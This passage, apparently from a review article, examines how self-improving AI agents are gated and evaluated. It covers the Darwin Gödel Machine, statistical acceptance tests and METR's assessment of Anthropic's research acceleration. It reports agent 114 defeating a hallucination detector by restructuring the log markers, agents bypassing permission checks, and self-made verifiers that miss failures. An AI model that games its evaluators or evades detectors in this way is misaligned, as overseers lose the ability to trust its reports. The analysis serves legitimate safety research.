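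However, the changes in those candidates were about one-thirtieth the size of the ones the classifiers had to judge, and a gate that accepted everything would have done just as well. With changes of the original size, the distance check accepted nothing. The check is also a yes-or-no rule based on the parameters, so the theorem would apply to it if unsafe candidates could occur wherever safe ones could. The theorem doesn't apply because there are no unsafe candidates within the permitted distance. It therefore matters whether someone has established that a region is safe, not whether the gate counts as a "classifier" or a "verifier".

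For small networks, Scrivens could calculate a value of *L* that is certain to be large enough. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, Scrivens estimated *L* from samples. In one training run, the check let 151 of 200 steps through without running a set of 50 safety prompts. At the end, the model scored 0.98 on the safety test and failed, because passing required 1.0. Scrivens nevertheless concludes that the guarantee does not depend on which safety test people use.

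### Gathering more evidence at each step

Scrivens's theorem assumes a fixed limit on the information the gate gets about each candidate. A gate could instead run more tests on each candidate as the series goes on. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) explains that Rényi divergence adds up over independent observations, so ten independent tests give ten times the divergence of one. If the number of tests grows without limit, so does the divergence, and the theorem no longer applies because no single *C* bounds it at every step.

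Surprisingly little extra testing can be enough. Suppose again that the safety score is noisy and the risk falls as 0.03/*n*², but the gate now averages several independent scores for each candidate. To keep accepting half of all safe candidates, it needs 4 scores for the first candidate, 12 for the tenth, 21 for the hundredth and 57 for the millionth. This gate meets both of Scrivens's conditions and remains useful.

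Adding more tests works only if each one provides new information, and tests often share blind spots. Suppose one unsafe candidate in a hundred behaves exactly like a safe one in every test the gate can run. Then *f*ₙ is at least *t*ₙ/100, however many tests there are. If the total risk is finite, the expected number of useful acceptances must be finite too. This is true however fast the risk falls, so shared blind spots are a more serious obstacle for real systems than Scrivens's theorem. To overcome them, a developer would have to find different kinds of tests, and might not know that any were missing.

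*PACE* (2026), which proposes a statistical gate for agents that rewrite their own instructions, notes that a new test set for every round would keep the statistics valid. But this would require a steady supply of new labelled examples, which such agents rarely have.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, reuse one pool of test tasks and settle for a weaker guarantee. Their gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted updates that lower the true score by at least a chosen margin. Each acceptance lets later tests be less strict, which reduces the problem of a shrinking error budget. The guarantee assumes that reusing the tasks inflates scores by no more than an amount the designers set in advance.

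In experiments with two language models on question-answering and programming tasks, an average of 2.78% of the updates that TRUST accepted made the agent worse, compared with 45.59% for a gate that accepted any candidate with a higher test score. But a limit on the share of bad updates still allows their number to grow as updates accumulate. At a limit of 5%, 1,000 accepted updates could include about 50 bad ones.

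## The Darwin Gödel Machine: benchmark scores as evidence

Developers of self-improving agents usually have a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring, rather than a proof or tens of thousands of fresh test tasks. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code and uses benchmark scores to decide which versions to build on. The researchers dropped the Gödel machine's proof requirement because they thought it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial.

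### How the system works

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with a single agent, made up of an existing language model and the code around it. That code supplies the model's instructions and tools and sets the order of its steps. The first agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The DGM changes only the code, so the model's weights stay fixed.

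Each round produces one new agent:

1. The system draws a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, worded as a feature request.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. Promising children attempt 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the strongest go on to another 140.
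5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

A child can therefore join with a lower score than its parent. The score matters in the first step, where an agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

Here *α* is the share of tasks the agent solved and *n* is the number of working children it has. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. With no working children, an agent that solves 40% gets 0.27 and one that solves 20% gets 0.05.

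The DGM benefited from keeping weaker agents. The best agent's ancestors include two that scored lower than their own parents, and a gate that required an improvement every time would have rejected both. But keeping weaker agents also means the DGM has no single incumbent for new agents to beat, and hardly any gate. The score is used to justify a claim only at the end, when someone picks the best agent in the archive and claims it is better than the first.

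The agents cannot change the rules of the archive, the way the system chooses parents, or the benchmark.

### What the scores show

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. In SWE-bench, an agent has to fix reported problems in real Python projects. Polyglot consists mostly of single-file exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions of the system that each had one feature removed. The table gives the best agent's score on the tasks used during the search.

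| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The DGM made ordinary engineering changes to its agents. It gave them tools for viewing selected lines of a file and replacing a single piece of text, had them attempt a task several times, and used another model call to choose the best attempt. Some of the gain therefore comes from doing more work per task, and Zhang and colleagues confirm that the better agents cost more to run.

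Most of the gain did not need recursion. When the first agent made every change, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 in the full DGM run. The remaining 11 points are the evidence that better agents make better changes, but the comparison is uneven. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of rounds, but the full run cost about $22,000, while the run without self-improvement cost about $10,000.

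A rising score can come from learning or just from more attempts, and telling them apart requires a comparison at equal budget. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that write and revise control programs for robots, and compared one long session with the best of three short ones that used the same total time. On their hardest set of simulated tasks, the best short session scored 1.6 points higher than the long one with GPT-5.6-sol and 2.8 points higher with Gemini-3.6-flash. For three slower models, splitting the time lowered the score by 5 to 24 points.

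The total gain is too large to be luck. By the Statistical Gödel Machine's formula, certifying a 30-point gain at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of success, would take about 200 fresh tasks. Certifying a single change worth 3 points would take about 20,000. SWE-bench Verified, the version of SWE-bench that Zhang and colleagues used, has 500 tasks, and the search used at most 200 of them, which leaves at least 300. The benchmark can therefore support a claim about the whole series of changes, but not about most of the individual changes.

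The SWE-bench result comes from a single run, which took about two weeks. On Polyglot, a much cheaper benchmark, three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

### Whether the gains carry over

Zhang and colleagues tested the best agents with models and benchmarks that had not been used to develop them. The agent developed on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did better than the first agent when both used other models, scoring 59.5% compared with 19.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 33.0% compared with 23.0% with o3-mini. On Polyglot, it scored 28.9%, compared with 14.2% for the first agent and 30.7% for the agent developed on Polyglot itself. This is good evidence that the DGM had found generally useful tools and had not just adapted to one set of tasks.

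Other transfers were weaker. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the Polyglot agent's model with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, the gain on Polyglot was little more than one point, or about three tasks. They count this as further evidence of generality, but one would also expect it if most of the changes had stopped helping.

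SWE-bench has since lost credibility. Zhang and colleagues chose the Verified version because people had checked that every task was solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). At least 59.4% of those tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

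These faults don't cancel the DGM's gain. Tests that reject correct solutions lower scores, and the first and last agents used the same model, so both had the same memorised training data to draw on. But an agent that makes several attempts and picks the best one might reproduce a memorised fix more reliably, which would raise its score even if it were no better at programming. The transfer to Polyglot is some reassurance, because Zhang and colleagues thought that benchmark was less likely to be in the training data.

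### An agent that defeated the detector

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use the DGM to make agents more honest. When its input was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result, although no tool had run. In one log it listed six database tests that it had not run, reported that all of them passed in 0.001 seconds, and declared the problem fixed.

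Each agent's final score was its average over three SWE-bench tasks, with a maximum of 2. An agent earned one point on a task if the log contained no invented tool use. If it passed that check, it could earn up to one more point for actually using tools in all its calls to the model.

To detect made-up tool use, the researchers had the agent's code write markers into the log whenever a tool actually ran. A model that imitated these log entries would copy the markers too, so markers in the model's own text meant that it had made up the entry. The agents could not see the detection code while they modified themselves, but the code that wrote the markers was part of each agent.

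After 150 rounds, two agents stood out. Agent 96 scored 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the logging and then tried several remedies, such as deleting a reported tool result from the output if no tool had run. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. The second replaced the marked log entries with a differently structured record, although the instructions prohibited changing the markers. The model could no longer copy markers into its text, so the detector found none, even though the model was still inventing tool results.

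Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking, which means that a system raises its measured score without solving the problem people care about. They print the code change but don't say why they examined it. A perfect score after two modifications may have looked suspicious. The score alone could not have revealed the problem, because an agent that had really stopped inventing results would also have scored 2.0.

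More data would not have helped either. Agent 114 would presumably have kept its perfect score on a million tasks, and the Statistical Gödel Machine would have certified the improvement. Hiding the detector helped somewhat, since Zhang and colleagues saw objective hacking more often when agents could read the detection code, but agent 114 defeated a detector it had never seen. The underlying mistake was to let the agent edit part of the evaluation system. Protecting an evaluator requires protecting everything that produces its input, including the logging.

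This could all have happened without any intention to cheat. A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a structured format, which a programmer might make for tidiness. The selection process would have favoured the change whatever the reason for it.

### Goodhart's law

Zhang and colleagues connect the episode to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. They quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), distinguish four ways this can happen:

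- Regressional: scores include luck, so choosing the highest score also selects for luck. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the best agent beat the first by 24 points. On the full benchmark it won by 16.5, and luck probably explains some of the difference.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds for ordinary scores fails at extreme ones. Frequent tool use is normally a sign that an agent is doing the work, but an agent could earn its second point by running a trivial command at every step.
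- Causal: the measure is a symptom of what people care about, and removing the symptom leaves the cause in place. Agent 114 removed the markers, and the inventions continued.
- Adversarial: someone with other aims exploits the measure. Roesner and Kohno did this when they planted tasks on which skipping certificate checks raised the score.

A larger sample of tasks corrects only the regressional form of Goodhart's law. The causal form requires another way to measure the same thing, such as comparing an agent's claims with the operating system's record of every command. The adversarial form makes choosing test tasks a security problem.

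### What kept the experiments safe

The DGM's safeguards did not depend on its benchmark scores. Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in an isolated environment with a time limit, allowed it to change only its own Python code, and monitored the changes. They report no sign of harmful or malicious behaviour. The archive also recorded each agent's ancestry, so people could trace a change and return to an earlier version.

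In the second step of each round, o1 sees the hidden tests for the task that the parent failed, so its proposal could in principle have given away the answer. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues looked through the logs and code changes by hand and found no hard-coded solutions.

Failed changes did almost no harm in the DGM because the archive kept the parent of each new agent. In the SWE-bench run, only 51.3% of the new agents could still do basic code editing, so nearly half of all self-modifications disabled the new agent. A system that had only one copy of itself and was already doing real work could not tolerate that failure rate.

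A child agent that also deleted its users' files would have joined the archive if it could still edit code. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, self-improvement could amplify misalignment over generations. They suggest including safety in the score, and they first tried this in their work on invented tool results. The agent that scored highest in that trial had disabled the detector.

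The benchmark scores in the Darwin Gödel Machine paper are evidence of improved capability. In a sandbox, with a fixed model, 80 rounds of search produced agents that solved many more tasks of the kinds tested than the first agent did. The scores do not show whether the next change would be an improvement, or whether any of the agents would be safe outside the sandbox.

### Scoring an agent by its descendants

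An agent that solves many tasks is not always a good starting point for further changes. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology introduced in 2025, therefore scores each agent by how well its descendants perform. Suppose one agent solves 45% of its tasks and its descendants never exceed 46%, while another solves 40% and has descendants that reach 55%. The DGM would select the first as a parent more often if both had the same number of children, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour the second.

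*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises the underlying theorem that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this descendant score could simulate a Gödel machine. But the true value depends on agents not yet built, so a real system has to estimate it from the benchmark scores of existing descendants. If agent 114's descendants inherited the missing markers, they would score perfectly too, which would raise the estimate for agent 114.

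### Hyperagents: changing the improver

In the DGM, the step in which o1 proposes improvements is fixed, and its instructions are specific to coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this step editable. In a hyperagent, a meta agent modifies both itself and the task agent that does the work. Parent selection and evaluation stayed fixed in the main experiments.

The researchers ran each method five times and reported the median. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The first hyperagent scored 0% and the best descendants scored 71%, compared with 63% for a human-designed system. A DGM adapted to the task by hand scored 59%, but the difference from the hyperagents was not statistically significant.

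They also tested whether the improver had improved. They took meta agents from earlier runs on paper review and robotics, prevented them from changing further, and gave each one 50 rounds to build an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The resulting agents scored 63%, while those built by the original meta agent in the same number of rounds scored 0%. Transferring only the meta agent gave 62%, compared with 10% for transferring only the task agent.

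This is close to the controlled comparison that Pu and colleagues ask for, and it is the best evidence so far that a language-model system has become better at improving agents. But the size of the gap is misleading. The starting agent scored 0% because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the gain may just be skill at fixing formats. The transferred improver was also faster, but there is little sign that it could get further. After 200 rounds of self-modification, hyperagents that began with transferred agents reached 64% and those that began from scratch reached 61%, which is not a significant difference.

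In another run, the system started from a human-written grader and raised the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. They also note that hiding the final test tasks prevents leaks but does not stop a hyperagent from gaming the scores it trains on.

### Losing safety over repeated updates

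A system can become less safe as its score rises, even if nobody attacks it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that learn from their own experience, including some built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading model. They found what they call misevolution: agents could become less safe as they accumulated memories, and some introduced security vulnerabilities when they created and reused tools.

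Gong and colleagues explain how a single bad solution can become permanent. In their example, two coding agents find the same way to bypass a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record, while the other gets a high score, saves the method as a reusable skill, and applies it to later tasks. A model trained on those tasks might learn the same shortcut.

They also warn against treating every loss of safety as drift. A loss of safety after one round of training shows that a model's safety is fragile, but to show that the damage builds up over many rounds, researchers have to test the versions in between as well as the last one. Similar failures in several descendants could also have a common cause other than inheritance. Roesner and Kohno's experiment on Hyperagents deals with part of this problem, because the insecure instruction persisted after they replaced the planted tasks with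 clean ones.

Few experiments measure both capability and safety. Pu and colleagues found that studies of reused improvement mechanisms focus more on capability gains than on whether constraints still hold or people can still intervene. As a result, there is evidence that self-modification can weaken safety, but no good estimate of how likely an accepted change is to do so. Nobody can work out the combined risk of a hundred changes without that estimate.

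### When a system builds its own tests

The DGM's benchmark came from outside the system. A robot in a new place may have no benchmark and have to judge its own success. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, agents practised on simulated scenes without instructions or an external judge. An agent running on Claude Opus 5 wrote a program to check whether it had placed an object correctly. It calibrated this verifier on 16 attempts. Only three of them had failed, and in all three the object had not moved.

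The verifier approved 699 later attempts, and it was wrong about 91% of them. The agent stopped trying as soon as the verifier reported success, so 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object. The agent saved the verifier's conclusion in its memory as a fact, which carried over to every later session. The run finished with a success rate of 4.6%, while two other runs with the same setup but without that verifier reached 15.5% and 23.6%.

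Three failures were far too few to test the verifier. Even if it had classified all three correctly, and all later failures had been similar, it could still have missed up to 63% of failures (the 95% upper limit). Later failures were evidently different, since a badly placed object has usually moved. The 91% figure is also so high partly because the robot rarely succeeded. Wang and colleagues measured lost performance here, not harm. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that on real hardware, a mistaken check can reinforce a faulty action that the robot then carries out.

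This was one run, but other self-made checks have done badly too. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) counts a program as failing when it keeps less than half its original performance. By that measure, the programs' own checks missed 52% of 168 failures in the video game Seaquest and 89% in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. In a replication with 16 new AppWorld programs, their own checks missed 95% of 112 failures, while a general-purpose monitor missed 62%. In the game Craftax, the checks missed none of the failures at the same threshold, but there were only eight.

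One remedy is to let the system keep its own tests and add one that it can't change. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proposes a design like this, called SEAL. An agent can revise both its behaviour and its tests, but a sealed audit compares each candidate with the incumbent before deployment. The audit allows a small decline, so losses can still add up over successive versions (bio-creep). Sealing the audit is also difficult. Wang and colleagues kept their final judge separate from the agents, but some agents still found ways round it, such as reading the exact shapes of objects from the simulator's files.

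External gates can also fail without anyone noticing. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a self-revising system that detects faked medical images. A five-character bug in its acceptance test gave the old and new versions the same score every time. The test counted ties as passes, so it accepted every proposal for a full batch of runs. The main evaluation used different code, and its results looked normal. In another failure, a batch of accepted changes together reversed the detector's behaviour. When the system most needed correcting, both versions scored near zero in every later test, so the gate could no longer separate good changes from bad ones.

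The developers added a check on the gate, so the system disregards a round's test unless the current version reproduces at least 70% of the predictions already known to be correct. The rule for ties also matters. The Statistical Gödel Machine rejects a candidate that only matches the current version, so the same bug would have made it reject every candidate, which is much easier to notice than accepting every one.

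## Anthropic in 2026: a company's evidence and an outside review

The Darwin Gödel Machine worked in a sandbox and never changed its model's weights. Anthropic uses each version of Claude to help build the next one, including its weights, and then sells the new version. People remain in control of the process, so Claude does not improve itself unaided. But it does a growing share of the work, and most of the evidence about that work is private.

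By May 2026, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before the company released a preview of its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the number of lines each engineer merged per day stayed about the same from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025, and rose more steeply in 2026. Lines of code are a weak proxy for research progress because a model can easily write more code than a job needs.

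In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027. Any such date depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Using only the February and August figures, a straight line reaches 50% in February 2027, while growth by a constant percentage each month reaches it by October 2026.

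### What Anthropic claimed in August

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks from its models. It requires regular Risk Reports and has rules for redacting them and for outside review. One threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Notes on an earlier version, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, describe this threshold as two years of progress compressed into one. A post on the forum LessWrong, *AI hallucinating misleading information*, quotes the definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress".

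In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low and said its models had not reached the threshold that would trigger additional safeguards. According to Webull's summary of the evidence, Anthropic's staff used its most capable models extensively, Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into production, and AI made research significantly faster but not twice as fast. The LessWrong post notes that Anthropic's own data showed capabilities growing faster than linearly.

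Anthropic lowered its confidence in this assessment because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate. A saturated test can't distinguish a model just short of a threshold from one well past it. The claim therefore depended more on estimates of research speed, which are harder to make.

The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but still called a true factor above two "plausible". Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models, read the private version and calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The phrase "Not yet by a factor of 2" fits 1.2 as well as 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic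 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Other criticism concerned the Risk Report's reasoning. In his review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi complained that Anthropic conceded several objections but left its conclusions unchanged. He also noted that Anthropic had replaced simple threshold definitions with more detailed ones. Detail can make a threshold easier to check, but Anthropic writes the thresholds, can reword them, and judges whether its own models have reached them.

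### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Earlier, in May 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's reasoning in the automated-research section of the February Risk Report, one of the original text and one of an expected revision. It advised readers to use the review of the original.

On 5 November 2026, Anthropic published two more documents. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

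The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assesses how fast the company was progressing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried out the assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computation used to train models), headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

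METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included models Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training runs finished between July and October.

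METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but this doesn't show that AI did. A company could also progress faster because it hired more researchers or had better ideas. METR could compare these explanations because it had data on headcount and on who contributed to which advances, but the 80% figure is still a judgment, not a measurement.

Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In interviews and informal Slack polls, those who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. This could be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. Suppose AI makes a share *p* of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest, such as waiting for training runs, unchanged. The overall speedup is then

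1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/12]

which equals 2 when *p* is about 55%. Staff may also have overestimated their productivity, and METR itself found these reports hard to interpret.

### How the estimate moves

METR tried other ways of analysing the benchmark data, and thezvi compares the result with Anthropic's earlier figures. The LessWrong user dprkay replotted METR's chart and found that a sudden jump followed by a smaller acceleration also fits well (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026).

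| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 | Bot Mutiny |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, in the documentation for a Haiku model | about 1.7 | thezvi |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | Bot Mutiny |
| Range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 | Bot Mutiny |
| A jump when the Mythos models arrived, then steady growth | 1.63 after the jump | dprkay |

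All these figures are above one, so some acceleration is likely, but the evidence does not settle whether the factor has reached two. The 95% interval extends well to either side of two, and the range across analyses is wider still. The interval comes from a single analysis, so it leaves out uncertainty about which analysis to use.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make comparisons with their models misleading.

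The difference between a one-time jump and a faster trend matters most for predicting future progress. Suppose scores used to rise by 15 points a year, and a new family of larger models adds 10 points once. Scores would rise 25 points that year, about 1.7 times the old rate, but only 15 the next. METR argued against a jump alone as the explanation, and dprkay's version still includes an acceleration of 1.63, but that version would put Anthropic further below its threshold.

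Even if the growth rate were measured perfectly, whether it reached the threshold of two could depend on how the threshold is defined. Anthropic's definition compares progress with the rate before AI assistance, while METR's baseline runs to October 2025, eight months after the release of Claude Code. If AI had already sped up research by an average of 10% during the baseline period, a factor of 1.9 over METR's baseline would be 2.09 over unassisted research. If only the acceleration caused by AI counts, and AI caused 80% of it, then 1.9 becomes 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. With both adjustments, the factor is 1.89.

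The score also covers only some kinds of work. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's caveat that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or language model can grade. Fixing a bug until the tests pass is such a task, but deciding which research project to start is not. If models improved quickly at tasks that can be graded this way and slowly at other work, AECI would overstate how much they could contribute to building their successors.

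### Reading a report without most of its evidence

The terms of access allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether important findings depended on it. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

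METR's staff can base their conclusions on the data they examined, but most readers have to rely largely on METR's word. In a text that uncutnews.ch reprinted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal, given what is at stake.

METR's funding and its prior expectations are both reasons to take its conclusion seriously. It is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations. According to thezvi, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not just confirming what it already believed. Anthropic's commercial incentives did not clearly favor one conclusion over another. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors might welcome faster progress but not news that its models had crossed a safety threshold.

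But METR relied on figures supplied by Anthropic, and two Anthropic researchers met METR's team frequently, did analysis for it and commented on its work. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. An error in Anthropic's records of older models could have affected both its own estimate and METR's, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate measurements would be.

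thezvi suggests that the published figures are only the part of the case that METR was allowed to make, and that a stronger case lies behind the redactions. METR's description is more cautious. It says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. The missing pages might strengthen the estimate or weaken it.

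Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its scaling policy, along with new safety and security measures.

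McCandlish's argument is a good reason not to publish a list of the techniques that sped up research, but a weaker reason to have only one outside group check the evidence. A second reviewer with the same access could repeat the analysis confidentially, without revealing anything to competitors. thezvi goes further and wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report.

### A claim about speed and a claim about safety

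AI research could go three times as fast without becoming dangerous if the models were still weak or the safeguards kept up, and it could become dangerous even at its old pace. According to METR, speed matters because a large acceleration could bring extreme and risky capabilities suddenly, before people have prepared for them. A doubling of the pace is supposed to give an early warning of this.

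METR's two conclusions about the July models therefore don't contradict each other, since an early warning should come while the risk is still low. But if the threshold had been crossed, the claim that the risk was low needs other evidence, such as what the models were unable to do. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

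That evidence can go out of date quickly. METR found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, although its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. It also saw signs that fully autonomous work by AI would soon play a larger role. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that in her view Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her claim is firmer than METR's official "plausible", but she was describing the company in the autumn, after several more months of progress.

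The claim of low risk is also narrow. It covers the danger from automated research, which Anthropic treats separately from misaligned models and from chemical and biological weapons. thezvi thinks it odd that the company leaves cyberattacks out of its main categories of catastrophic risk. The rating for the models of 15 July does not carry over to their successors, so it does not assess the series of changes that a self-improving system would go through.

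Anthropic finished training Models 3 and 4 in the 16 weeks between 15 July and the publication of METR's review. At 1.9 times the old pace, 16 weeks of research produce about as much progress as seven months did before. Each outside review of this kind describes the company at an earlier stage, and the gap between the review and the current models grows as research speeds up.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had raised a related problem. Some observers see the growing use of AI at leading companies as evidence that fully automated AI research is on the way, while others expect obstacles. The report warns that new evidence may not settle this dispute in time. METR's data show how that could happen. A one-off jump and a lasting acceleration can look much the same over a year,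 and telling them apart takes data from several more models. If the acceleration is real, those models are the ones people wanted to be warned about.

### Putting AI to work on safety

If AI speeds up work on capabilities, it might also speed up work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this with agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. Two of the three researchers were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. Their agents searched for ways to train other models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour:

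| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request when someone disguises it |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool result |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false, under pressure |
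| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

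1. An agent reads the survey and the results so far, searches the web and chooses a method.
2. It describes the method in a short paper, which it cannot change after seeing the result.
3. Monitors check the code against the rules and against the paper. The agent may not use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the target model, which has between about 2 and 7 billion parameters, for roughly 30 minutes on one processor.
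5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model and shares the result with all five agents.

The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closes. On a benchmark *b* with a top score of 1,

closed(*b*) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

so a rise from 60% to 80% closes half the gap. The evaluator combines three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 40%, 40% and 10% of the gaps scores about 25%, and one that closes 40%, 40% and 0% scores zero. This makes it harder to win by exploiting one benchmark. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single benchmark, the result did not generalise.

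Methods also had to preserve general ability. The evaluator disqualified a model if its 95% confidence interval on any of three tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following lay entirely below the original model's. This rule catches clear declines but allows small ones, which could add up over a long series of models, a problem known as bio-creep.

### What the new methods achieved

The agents improved the score on all ten failures. For each failure, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark that the agents did not know existed. For further tests, Chen and colleagues chose among the leading methods by highest held-out score. The chosen methods kept their benefit on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In Petri, an audit that tests a model in adversarial conversations of one, three or five turns, models trained with these methods did better than the untrained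 models in almost every case.

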